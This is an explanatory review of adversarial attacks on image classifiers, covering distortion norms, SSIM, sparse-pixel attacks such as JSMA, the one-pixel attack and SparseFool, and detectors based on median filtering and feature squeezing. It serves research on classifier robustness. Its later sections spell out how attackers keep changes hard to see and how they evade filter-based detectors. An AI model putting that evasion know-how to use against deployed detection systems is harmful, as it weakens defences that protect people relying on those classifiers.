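# Unrestricted adversarial images compared: colour change, added detail, visible distortion and detectability

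## What unrestricted adversarial images are and how distortion is measured

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers in current research are deep neural networks trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. The network computes a score for every label, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and returns the label with the highest probability. ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 kinds of object, is a common source of training and test images.

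An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) traces the discovery to 2013, when Szegedy and co-workers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog and the network AlexNet labelled the result an ostrich. An attack is a method for making such images. The attacker knows the classifier's internal parameters in a white-box attack but sees at most its outputs in a black-box attack.

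The success rate of an attack is the share of images for which it makes the classifier err, but papers differ in what they count as an error. *ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) counts a success whenever the classifier gives the altered image a different label from the original, even if the original's label was wrong. The ResNet-50 used in the experiments, a 50-layer network, classified only 72.6% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, so some of the successes may be changes from one wrong label to another.

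Transferability is an attack's success rate on a classifier other than the one the attacker made the images for. It can be far lower than the success rate on the original classifier. In *EdgeFool*, Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2019) ran an attack by Carlini and Wagner that misled an 18-layer ResNet more than 99% of the time, but only 2% of the resulting images misled AlexNet and 4% misled ResNet-50.

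### Pixel-difference norms

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, usually from 0 (black) to 255 (white). A colour image has three such grids, or channels, for red, green and blue. Subtracting the original from the altered image leaves a grid of differences, δ, and a norm condenses that grid into one number. Four norms matter for these attacks:

- L0 is the number of entries in δ that are not zero, or how many pixels changed.
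- L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, Σ|δᵢ|.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(Σδᵢ²).
- L-infinity is the largest single change, max|δᵢ|.

As an example, a single-channel image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total) is altered in three ways, assuming that no change pushes a pixel value outside its allowed range.

| Alteration | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
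| 100 pixels changed by 255 | 100 | 25,500 | 2,550 | 255 |
| Every pixel changed by 4 | 50,176 | 200,704 | 896 | 4 |
| Every pixel changed by 40 | 50,176 | 2,007,040 | 8,960 | 40 |

Changing a hundred pixels by 255 each gives an L2 distance of √(100 × 255²) = 10 × 255 = 2,550. Changing all 50,176 pixels by 4 gives √50,176 × 4 = 224 × 4 = 896, and changing them all by 40 gives 224 × 40 = 8,960.

The uniform change of 40 has the largest L1 and L2 distances of the three and ties for the largest L0 distance. On a greyscale photograph, however, it looks like a brighter exposure. The same change to only the red channel of a colour photograph produces a warm tint, which a viewer might attribute to evening light. Turning a hundred black pixels white gives less than a third of the L2 distance but would probably be noticed sooner. L-infinity does give these white specks the largest distance, 255, but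 it would give the same value if only one pixel changed from black to white.

The norms also do not depend on where the changes fall. Raising a random half of the pixels by 40 and lowering the rest by 40 gives the same four values as the uniform change, but covers the picture in heavy grain.

Published figures often use another scale. *Foolbox* (2017), a Python toolbox for testing classifiers, divides differences by the permitted range, so a change of 4 becomes 4/255, or about 0.016. It also offers a mean squared distance, which doesn't grow with image size because it averages the squared differences over all pixels.

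Researchers knew early on that these numbers are a poor measure of how similar two images look to people. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner used L0, L2 and L-infinity because earlier work had, but acknowledged that no distance metric perfectly matches human judgements of similarity. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter pointed out in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (2018) that two images can look alike without being close in an Lp norm. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for perceptual similarity. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives examples of both failures. A slight rotation produces a large distance even though people barely see the change, while removing a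 few important edges produces a small distance but a marked change in what people see.

### Restricted, unrestricted and sparse-pixel attacks

A restricted attack minimises or caps one of these norms. The Basic Iterative Method, for example, caps the L-infinity norm. It repeatedly shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the classifier's error, and after each step it clips any pixel that differs from its original value by more than a fixed amount ε. DeepFool looks for the smallest L2 change that moves the image across the boundary between two labels.

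An unrestricted attack has no such limit on its pixel changes. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, set the two problems side by side. With F for the classifier and x for the original image, the usual task is to find the smallest δ for which F(x + δ) ≠ F(x). They proposed instead to look for any image x* such that

$$\Omega(x^*) = \Omega(x) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x^*) \neq F(x),$$

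where Ω stands for the human visual system. Nobody can compute Ω, so in practice the attacker has to pick a kind of alteration that ought to leave the human label alone. Hosseini and Poovendran relied on shape bias, the finding from psychology that people name objects by shape more than by other features, and changed only colours.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest that left the problem of Ω to human judges. Attackers could submit any image to a classifier that had to answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain. Since an arbitrary image has no labelled original nearby, the judges had to supply the true label. An attack counted only if they agreed unanimously on one of the two objects while the classifier confidently chose the other. The image therefore had to be unambiguous, but it did not have to look natural.

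Sparse-pixel attacks change few pixels, each possibly by a large amount. They are formally restricted, because the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack limits L0, the number of changed pixels, and SparseFool minimises L1 as a workable substitute for L0. Neither norm keeps the individual changes small. Changing one pixel by 255 adds as much to L1 as changing 255 pixels by 1, whereas under L2 the single large change measures about 16 times as much. SparseFool's only limit on an individual pixel is that its value must stay between 0 and 255. The resulting specks can be plainly visible, and the EdgeFool paper of Shamsabadi and colleagues describes SparseFool's changes as large and prominent. Studies compare sparse-pixel attacks with recolourings and other unrestricted attacks because both can leave marks that a person might notice.

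### Colour spaces and spatial frequency

Red, green and blue values are awkward for describing a change of colour because changing any one of them also changes brightness. Attacks that alter colour or detail therefore usually convert the image to another colour space, make the change there and convert back.

HSV describes each pixel by hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, which runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. Saturation runs from grey to the fullest version of the colour. Value is the largest of the pixel's red, green and blue numbers. Hosseini and Poovendran treated value as carrying an object's structure and left it unchanged, but value is only a rough guide to how light a colour looks. For example, half a turn of the hue wheel changes full yellow to full blue, which has the same maximum value but looks far darker.

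Lab separates lightness from colour more carefully. Its L channel runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white), its a channel from green at −128 to red at +127, and its b channel from blue at −128 to yellow at +127. Full yellow has an L of about 97 and full blue about 32. Lab's designers also aimed for perceptual uniformity, meaning that equal distances in the space should look like roughly equal differences. Red-green-blue space lacks this property. According to *Natural Color Fool* (2022), Laidlaw and Feizi moved a recolouring attack to a related space, CIELUV, for that reason. Separate channels also let an attacker choose whether to disturb lightness or colour. ColorFool changes only a and b, while EdgeFool, which strengthens fine detail, changes only L.

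Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness or colour varies from one place to the next. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while grass, hair, sharp edges and a lone white pixel on a dark ground have high ones. A uniform tint adds no spatial variation.

The distinction matters because many defences smooth the image. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a small window around it. If eight pixels in a three-by-three window have the value 120 and one has 255, the median is 120 and the speck disappears. If an attack raises all nine by 40, the median also rises by 40 and the tint remains. In the ColorFool experiments, filters exposed restricted attacks more often than recolourings, and Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest that frequency is one reason.

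In *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE*, Xiang, Liu and Zheng (2021) split an image into low- and high-frequency parts and altered only the high-frequency ones, reasoning that human eyes are insensitive to changes there. This is plausible for weak changes spread over a textured surface, but it cannot hold for strong ones, because people do notice white specks, which are also high-frequency changes.

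### The structural similarity index

The structural similarity index, SSIM, is an attempt to score a pair of images in a way closer to human vision than a norm. The computation compares the two images inside a small window, moves the window across the picture, and averages the results. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered image,

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}.$$

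Here μ is the average pixel value in the window, σ² is the variance, and σ_xy is the covariance, which is high when light and dark fall in the same places in both windows. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values up to 255, keep the formula stable when the other terms are close to zero. The score is 1 when the two windows are identical.

SSIM can differ sharply between two alterations that are the same size under all four norms. Suppose a window has an average of 120 and a variance of 100. The uniform change of 40 raises the average to 160 but leaves the variance and covariance at 100, so the terms with σ cancel and SSIM is about 0.96. If a random half of the pixels instead rise by 40 and the other half fall by 40, the average stays near 120 and the covariance near 100, but the variance climbs to about 1,700 and SSIM drops to roughly 0.14.

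*Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) proposed replacing the norms with SSIM. Its SSIM-limited attacks fooled classifiers trained on adversarial images about as often as an established norm-based attack did, or more often, and the resulting images reportedly looked better. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which contain very small pictures, so the result may not hold for full photographs. SSIM can also miss recolouring, because researchers often compute it on greyscale versions of the two images. A recolouring that leaves the grey levels unchanged then scores close to 1, however odd its colours.

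### Three questions about visibility

Papers on adversarial images have used "imperceptible" or "undetectable" to mean that people do not notice the alteration, that an automated quality score does not fall, or that a filter-based detector does not flag the image. An image that meets one of these criteria may not meet the others.

In some human tests, participants see the altered picture beside the original, while in others they see it alone and judge whether it looks real. Similarly, a full-reference quality score such as SSIM compares the picture with the original, while a no-reference score rates the picture by itself. Filter-based detectors, as in feature squeezing, compare the classifier's outputs before and after simplifying the image, and the detection rate is the share of adversarial images that they flag. Robustness to filtering is the share of adversarial images that still fool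 the classifier after filtering. An image can remain misclassified after filtering and still be detected, because the filter changed the probabilities by more than the detector's threshold.

If an attack turns a beige wall in a photograph blue, someone who never saw the original has little reason to suspect the change. A full-reference score that accounts for colour will fall, because the wall no longer matches the original. A median filter leaves a large blue area blue, so the classifier's output may barely change after filtering, and a detector that relies on that change may not flag the image. By contrast, people may miss faint high-frequency noise even next to the original, while a filter may expose it easily.

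### A formal definition

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found that authors had used the term "unrestricted adversarial example" loosely, and drew four informal properties from earlier benchmarks and competitions. First, an attacker has modified an image in a way that no pixel-difference norm characterises. Second, a person would still give the image the same label. Third, the classifier mislabels it but labelled the original correctly. Fourth, a person who sees the image on its own does not think it has been modified. This last property is stricter than the contest rules of Brown and colleagues, which required only that the object be obvious.

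Their formal version starts from an image x with exactly one correct label, which the classifier f identifies. A transformation without a norm limit in pixel space produces x′. Write P_H(y | x) for the distribution of labels y that human annotators give to x, and R_H(x) for a human rating of how real x looks. Then x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if three conditions hold:

1. The most common human label is the same for both images: argmax P_H(y | x′) = argmax P_H(y | x).
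2. The classifier disagrees with it: f(x′) ≠ argmax P_H(y | x′).
3. The mean ratings of altered and original images differ by no more than a tolerance Δ: |E R_H(x′) − E R_H(x)| ≤ Δ.

In their own tests, people rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), and Δ was 0.2, a twentieth of the scale's range.

The definition of Fazlija and colleagues requires that f classify the original image correctly, which prevents attacks from inflating their success rates by counting images that f already mislabelled. Xiang and colleagues use a broader definition, in which any image that the classifier mislabels is an unrestricted adversarial example, and Hosseini and Poovendran explicitly counted misclassified originals as adversarial images with zero perturbation. The definition of Fazlija and colleagues also excludes pictures that a generative model produces from scratch, because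 there is no original to compare them with. Akhtar and colleagues, by contrast, had defined an unrestricted attack by its replacement of a natural image with a synthetic one.

An unrestricted attack may still use a norm. Several attacks encode the image as a compact list of numbers, its latent representation, and limit how much those numbers can change. Fazlija and colleagues count such attacks as unrestricted because a small change in the latent representation can change the decoded pixels by any amount.

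The third condition compares altered pictures with the collection the originals came from. ImageNet contains many old, low-resolution and badly lit photographs, so an altered picture with the same flaws can pass. Because the condition concerns averages, it applies to an attack's output as a whole more than to any single picture, and a few glaring failures can go unnoticed among many good results. It is also demanding, and none of the six unrestricted attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested met it. Most authors still call such methods unrestricted attacks, meaning only that no norm limits the pixel changes.

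## Sparse-pixel attacks and median filtering, 2016–2019

An attacker who wants to change as few pixels as possible cannot try every combination. A 28-by-28 picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, which gives about 307,000 ways to pick two and 80 million ways to pick three. Finding the smallest number of pixels that must change (the minimum L0) is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Sparse-pixel attacks therefore use shortcuts, and the choice of shortcut affects how many pixels they change and by how much.

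### How the early attacks choose pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), which they presented at a security conference in 2016. It is a white-box attack and a targeted one, meaning that the attacker picks the wrong label in advance. The Jacobian is a table of derivatives, ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ, each giving the rate at which the network's score for label j rises as pixel i gets brighter. A useful pixel raises the score of the target label t and lowers the other scores taken together. JSMA gives such a pixel the saliency

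$$S_i=\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\left|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

and gives every other pixel zero.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack looks for pairs and adds up their derivatives before it applies the test. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel raises the target's score at a rate of 5 but raises the other scores at a combined rate of 0.1. Another lowers the other scores by a total of 6 but lowers the target's by 0.5. Neither qualifies alone, but together they raise the target's score by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9. The attack turns both pixels fully white, recalculates the derivatives and picks another pair. It stops when the network returns the target label or when it reaches its limit on changed pixels.

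Papernot and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake each of 30,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection for each of the other nine digits, changing up to 14.5% of the pixels. The attack succeeded in 97.1% of the 270,000 attempts, and successful attempts changed an average of 32 pixels, or 4.02% of the image. A version that blackened pixels succeeded only 64.7% of the time, though its changes seemed harder to see.

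Papernot and colleagues also recruited 349 people online, showed them digits, and asked whether each picture was a digit and, if so, which one. Participants named 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly. They named about 90% correctly when white specks covered up to 14.29% of the pixels, and 71% when the specks covered more. These results support the claim that the images keep their human label. Papernot and colleagues concluded that people "cannot perceive the perturbation", but the test did not measure whether anyone noticed the specks, and someone can read a 7 correctly while seeing specks around it.

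Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, starts with permission to change every pixel and narrows the set, whereas JSMA starts with an unaltered image and adds pixels. It runs an L2 attack, freezes the pixels that contribute least to the misclassification at their original values, and repeats the process on the rest until too many pixels are frozen for the L2 attack to succeed. The result is the last successful image. In the average case, the attack changed 16 pixels of an MNIST digit, compared with 45 and 56 for two versions of JSMA. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, it changed 13 pixels, compared with 58 and 110.

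JSMA also needs a lot of memory for larger pictures. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tried it on ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and ran out of memory on a computer with 64 gigabytes. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack worked on these photographs, taking 10 to 16 minutes per picture and changing 0.3% to 0.5% of the pixels, roughly 150 to 250. The largest change in a picture averaged about nine tenths of the full brightness range. Measured by L2, these images were about ten times as far from the originals as those from Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which changed a third to a half of all pixels by much smaller amounts.

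Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the number of pixels to one. Their black-box attack needs only the probabilities that the network returns. It searches by differential evolution, combining candidate changes into new ones and keeping those that do more to lower the probability of the correct label. According to a survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), the search keeps a population of 400 candidates, each giving the pixel's two coordinates and its red, green and blue values.

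By changing one pixel, Su and colleagues could change the label of 68.36% of the test images in one version of CIFAR-10 and 16.04% of the ImageNet test images, which are full-sized photographs. The network's average confidence in the wrong label was 73% on CIFAR-10 and 23% on ImageNet. Results on CIFAR-10 depend on which version of the data the attacker uses. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) reports success rates of 64% to 72% for three networks on the version distributed by the website Kaggle, but 23% to 35% on the original. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) reports that a network can be vulnerable to this attack but not to the usual attacks that spread changes across the image, or the other way round.

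### SparseFool step by step

By 2018 an attacker could choose between methods that were too slow for photographs and a one-pixel search that usually failed on them. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018), in *SparseFool*, wanted an attack that would change few pixels and still run quickly on large images. L1, their substitute for L0, is far easier to minimise and tends to put the change into a few pixels. With k(x) for the label of image x, and l and u for the lowest and highest values that each pixel may take, the problem is

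$$\min_{r}\|r\|_1\quad\text{subject to}\quad k(x+r)\neq k(x),\quad l\le x+r\le u.$$

Limits on pixel values matter more for sparse attacks than for others. A sparse attack concentrates the whole change in a handful of pixels, so it may produce values such as 600 or −200, outside the valid range of 0 to 255. An attack that changes every pixel slightly pushes hardly any of them out of range, and clipping those few makes no real difference. Modas and colleagues showed the problem with a version of DeepFool adapted to L1, which misled the network VGG-16 on almost every ImageNet picture by changing 0.037% of the pixels. When they clipped the results to the valid range, the success rate fell to 13%.

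SparseFool takes the limits into account at each step. It relies on an observation about classifiers, that the boundary between two labels is nearly flat close to a typical image. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Run DeepFool from the current image x to find a nearby point x_B on the boundary with another label.
2. Compute the direction w at right angles to the boundary at x_B. This is the gradient of the new label's score minus the gradient of the old label's score.
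3. Treat the boundary as a plane through x_B at right angles to w.
4. Find the entry d where w is largest in absolute value, and change only that entry, by just enough to reach the plane: $r_d = \frac{|w^\top(x-x_B)|}{|w_d|}\,\mathrm{sign}(w_d)$.
5. Clip the entry to its allowed range. If the image has not reached the plane, set this entry aside and repeat step 4 with the next-largest entry of w.
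6. Once the image reaches the plane, check the classifier's label. If it has not changed, return to step 1 from the new image.

For example, an image might have only three entries, with values 100, 50 and 200, and w might be (5, 2, 1). To reach the plane, the sum of each change times its entry in w must be 900. Raising the first entry takes the least L1 change, since each unit adds 5 to the sum. It would have to rise by 180, but it reaches the maximum of 255 after rising 155, which adds 775. Raising the second entry by 62.5 adds the remaining 125, so the third entry stays the same and the total L1 change is 217.5. The smallest L2 change would instead raise the three entries by 150, 60 and 30, a total of 240. In a photograph with 150,000 entries, an attack that minimises L1 change in this way alters a few hundred values, while one that minimises L2 change alters nearly all of them.

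Step 6 is necessary because the boundary is only locally flat. A large change to a few pixels can move the image to where the boundary has curved away from the plane. To reduce repetitions, Modas and colleagues aimed at a plane through x + λ(x_B − x), with λ of at least 1. A larger λ puts the plane further beyond the boundary, which makes the attack faster and more reliable but alters more pixels. They used a λ of 1 for MNIST and 3 for CIFAR-10.

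The table gives the median share of pixels that each attack changed in tests by Modas and colleagues, with the approximate number of pixels for the two collections of small images. For these tests, they extended the one-pixel attack to use two pixels if one was not enough, then three, and so on.

| Images | Network | SparseFool | JSMA | Extended one-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 1.66% (13) | 4.85% (38) | 9.43% (74) |
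| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 1.07% (11) | 2.25% (23) | 0.15% (1–2) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1.27% (13) | 3.91% (40) | 0.20% (2) |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.18% | – | – |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.23% | – | – |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 0.29% | – | – |
| ImageNet | Inception-v3 | 0.14% | – | – |

SparseFool's success rate was 99.93% on MNIST and 100% everywhere else. The share of pixels it changed averaged 0.21% across the four ImageNet networks, or about 105 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. On CIFAR-10 the extended one-pixel attack needed far fewer pixels than SparseFool, because SparseFool minimises L1 on a flat approximation of the decision boundary, which often does not give the sparsest solution. But the one-pixel attack took between 100 and 310 seconds per small image, so Modas and colleagues tried it on only 100 of them and did not run it on ImageNet. SparseFool took less than a second on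 small images and 5 to 10 seconds on photographs.

As a control, Modas and colleagues set randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255, matching SparseFool's median number of changes in each channel. These random changes altered the label of 10% to 18% of the ImageNet pictures, so the choice of pixels accounts for most of SparseFool's success.

The altered pixels often lay on parts of the image that people also consider important, such as an animal's head. Even so, the images transferred poorly, and those made for one ImageNet network misled another between 8% and 28% of the time. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial images as well as ordinary ones, helped only a little. Against a ResNet-18 trained on L-infinity attacks, SparseFool had to change 2.44% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 image (25 pixels) instead of 1.27% (13 pixels), and it ran no slower.

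### Whether the altered pixels are visible

Modas and colleagues judged the change in their sparsest images to be invisible or, where it was a single pixel, easy to ignore. It became more visible as the number of changed pixels grew, and in some images it was "far from imperceptible". They did not test this with participants, so these are the impressions of people who knew where to look. Their examples do suggest that the number of changed pixels can vary widely even when the median is low, because an attack that changes 0.2% of the pixels in a typical photograph will change many more in a difficult one.

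They also proposed a remedy, which is to set the algorithm's limits l and u so that every pixel stays within ±δ of its original value, instead of using 0 and 255. In a test on 100 ImageNet pictures, SparseFool always succeeded whatever the value of δ. It had to change more pixels when δ was small, but above a δ of about 25 the number hardly varied. An attacker can therefore avoid extreme changes, such as turning a dark pixel white, with almost no increase in the number of pixels changed.

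*Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) made a similar trade with the evolutionary search, allowing five pixels instead of one and scoring candidates partly on how little they changed those pixels. The average change was 19.39 per colour channel. The researchers, again relying on their own judgement, found that the images looked as good as those from the one-pixel attack or better, with few or none of the five pixels noticeable.

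Both methods limit the size of a change regardless of where it falls. A pixel that differs from its neighbours by 25 can stand out against a clear sky but is easy to miss in grass, where neighbouring pixels already differ by that much. SparseFool picks pixels purely by their effect on the classifier, so it may well choose some in the sky. But its limits apply to each pixel separately, so an attacker could allow large changes in textured areas and almost none in smooth ones. The attack would then probably need more pixels, because some of the most effective ones could barely be changed.

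### Median filtering

A median filter can easily remove an altered pixel that differs sharply from its surroundings, because it replaces the pixel with the median of those nearby. Papernot and colleagues had noticed that the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in their adversarial digits than in the originals, and suggested that a defender might use this to detect adversarial images.

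Suppose that an attacker has set the centre of a three-by-three patch to 255:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 101 |
| 102 | **255** | 103 |
| 103 | 104 | 102 |

The nine values in order are 100, 101, 101, 102, 102, 103, 103, 104 and 255. The median is the fifth value, so the filter replaces 255 with 102, and the altered pixel blends in with the surrounding pixels. An averaging filter would do worse. It would replace 255 with the mean, 119, leaving a faint bright spot at the centre, and would spread the spot to the eight neighbours because their averages also include 255.

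The result would be the same if the attacker had set the centre to 127, within SparseFool's limit of 25, because the median depends only on the order of the values and 127 is still the highest of the nine. So a limit on the size of each change can help hide a pixel from people without stopping the filter from removing it. To control the median of a three-by-three window directly, an attacker has to push at least five of the nine values in the same direction, and such a cluster is no longer a sparse change in that part of the image.

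The filter's effect also depends on the window size and on how the software picks a median from an even number of values. Xu and colleagues mostly used a two-by-two window, which holds four values, and their software took the larger of the middle two. The filter therefore keeps two white pixels in the same window but removes two black ones.

Median filters keep the edges of large objects sharp. If six pixels in a three-by-three window have the value 50 and three have the value 200, the median is 50, whereas the mean would be 100. But median filters erase thin details, because a line one pixel wide fills only three of the nine places in the window. Classifiers use such details, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments the ImageNet classifier's accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 69.7% without filtering to 65.4% with a two-by-two filter and 62.1% with a three-by-three filter.

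Xu and colleagues started with images that the classifier labelled correctly, and Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack made it mislabel all of them. Applying a two-by-two median filter restored the correct label for about 85% of the altered ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, filtering restored it for 85% to 88% of the images altered by the same attack and 76% to 84% of those altered by JSMA. The robustness of these sparse-pixel attacks to filtering, measured as the share of images still mislabelled, was therefore between 12% and 24%.

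### Feature squeezing

A defender who filtered every incoming picture would lose accuracy on all the unaltered ones. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed using the filter as a test, in a method they called feature squeezing and published in its final form in 2018. The classifier labels the original picture as usual, and the filtered copy serves only to decide whether to trust that label. The procedure has four steps:

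1. Run the classifier on the image x and keep its list of probabilities, g(x).
2. Make a simplified copy of the image and run the classifier on that too.
3. Add up the absolute differences between the two lists, which gives their L1 distance, ‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁.
4. Flag the image as adversarial if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The distance ranges from 0, when the two lists are the same, to 2, when the classifier is certain of one label before filtering and of another after. For example, a classifier might give an altered picture of a dog the probabilities 0.90 for wolf, 0.06 for dog and 0.04 for fox before filtering, and 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 after. The distance is then 0.80 + 0.79 + 0.01 = 1.60. Xu and colleagues' threshold for ImageNet was about 1.21, so the detector would flag this picture. If the probabilities after filtering were 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, the classifier would still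 choose "dog", but the distance would be only 1.00, so the detector would not flag the picture even though filtering had undone the attack.

To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues ran the procedure on unaltered images and chose a value that no more than 5% of them exceeded. This required no adversarial images, so the threshold doesn't depend on guessing which attack will be used. The threshold for the best detector varied greatly between datasets, from 0.0029 on MNIST, where simplifying a black-and-white digit hardly affects the classifier, to 1.14 on CIFAR-10. With a threshold of 1.21, the detector flags an image only if more than 60% of the probability moves from some labels to others.

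Xu and colleagues simplified images in three ways: median filtering, reducing the number of colour levels, and non-local smoothing, which replaces each small patch with an average of similar patches from a wider area. The joint detector applies several of these and uses the largest of the distances. They tested it on eleven attacks, counting each targeted attack twice, once for each choice of target label. The table gives the percentage of successful adversarial images that the joint detector flagged and, for CIFAR-10, the percentages for two of the simplifications on their own. A range covers the two choices of target. The Fast Gradient Sign Method is a one-step forerunner of the Basic Iterative Method.

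| Attack | Norm | MNIST, joint | CIFAR-10, joint | ImageNet, joint | CIFAR-10, 16 colour levels | CIFAR-10, median filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Gradient Sign Method | L-infinity | 100 | 20.8 | 43.4 | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| Basic Iterative Method | L-infinity | 97.9 | 55.0 | 64.4 | 15.0 | 55.0 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L-infinity | 100 | 98.1–100 | 97.9–100 | 81.1–88.6 | 98.1–100 |
| DeepFool | L2 | – | 77.4 | 78.6 | 64.2 | 71.7 |
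| Carlini and Wagner | L2 | 100 | 100 | 91.5–100 | 93.6–98.0 | 97.9–100 |
| Carlini and Wagner | L0 | 91.1–93.8 | 98.1–100 | 98.2–100 | 17.9–19.2 | 98.1–100 |
| JSMA | L0 | 100 | 83.7–88.5 | – | 0–4.1 | 83.7–88.5 |

The joint detector flagged 98.2% of the successful adversarial images on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet. Each attack started from 100 images, and half of the results were used to set up the detector, so each table entry is based on about 50 images and differences of a few points mean little. The false-alarm rate on new images was close to the 5% target for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but reached 8.3% for ImageNet. That rate would be a serious burden where attacks are rare. If 10 images in 10,000 were adversarial, the ImageNet detector would catch about 9 of them but also flag more than 800 normal ones.

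The threshold has a large effect on such figures. In an earlier note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) used the median filter alone and picked the threshold that gave the most correct decisions on an even mix of adversarial and unaltered images. The detector caught 95% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images but also flagged 20% of the unaltered ones. The classifier labelled only 78.3% of the unaltered images correctly, and its unstable answers probably caused many of the false alarms.

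### Why smoothing suits L0 attacks

Reducing the number of colour levels rounds each pixel to the nearest value that remains. With 16 levels per channel, these values are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255. A pixel of 100 becomes 102, and if an attacker raises it to 104, it still becomes 102. A pixel that an attacker has set to 255 stays at 255. Rounding therefore removes many of the small changes typical of L2 and L-infinity attacks but keeps large ones. Some small changes also survive. For example, raising a pixel from 110 to 114 changes its rounded value from 102 to 119.

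By contrast, an L0 attack restricts how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, so it usually makes each change as large as possible. Xu and colleagues compare the result to salt-and-pepper noise, the scattered black and white dots that median filters remove particularly well. In the table, reducing images to 16 colour levels caught at most 19.2% of the images from the L0 attacks on CIFAR-10, while the median filter caught at least 83.7%.

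The difference between the two methods is less clear than this explanation suggests. On CIFAR-10, the median filter also did at least as well as reducing the colour levels against the L2 and L-infinity attacks. On ImageNet, reducing each channel to eight levels caught 84% to 100% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack. In their earlier note, Xu and colleagues suggested that simple methods work so broadly against Carlini and Wagner's attacks because these attacks change the image as little as possible, which makes them effective but also makes the changes easy to undo.

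The low figures for the Fast Gradient Sign Method and the Basic Iterative Method fit that account. Xu and colleagues were surprised that two of the oldest and simplest attacks were the hardest to detect on colour images. They suspected that the changes these attacks made survived the simplification more often because they were larger than those of the newer attacks. If so, an attack that does not limit the size of its changes could be even harder for this detector to flag, provided that the changes are not isolated pixels.

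### Attackers who know about the filter

All these detection rates come from attacks that took no account of the detector. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested attacks by someone who knows about it. Median smoothing alone gave no protection. For every MNIST and CIFAR-10 original they tried, they could produce an image that the classifier still got wrong after filtering, and on average these images were no further from the originals than ones made without regard to the filter. Combining the filter with fewer colour levels, as in the detector that Xu and colleagues had proposed at that time, made attacks somewhat harder on MNIST but did not prevent them on either dataset.

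He et al. measured distance by L2, and their attack could change every pixel. Their result therefore shows that median smoothing fails as a general defence, but not that an attacker restricted to a few isolated pixels could get past the filter. The way the median works makes that much harder.

Xu and colleagues replied in the 2018 version of their paper by running He and colleagues' attack against their own MNIST classifier, with a much lower threshold of 0.0029. The attack succeeded for 68% of the images instead of all of them. When it had to produce a particular wrong label, the success rate fell to 44% or 24%, depending on the label. They also objected that many of the successful images looked suspicious or were unreadable. When they limited the change at any pixel to 0.3 of the brightness range, a common limit for MNIST, the success rate was 1% for any wrong label and 0% for a particular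 one. Varying the rounding at random reduced the unlimited attack's success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who prepared for the randomness raised it to about 47%.

The reply has two weaknesses. Xu and colleagues tested only MNIST, because they lacked a suitable version of the non-local smoothing used in their colour-image detectors. He and colleagues had already remarked that MNIST suits feature squeezing unusually well, since its digits are nearly black and white and have large uniform areas. The limit of 0.3 is also an L-infinity norm, which is a poor guide to whether anyone would notice the changes it allows.

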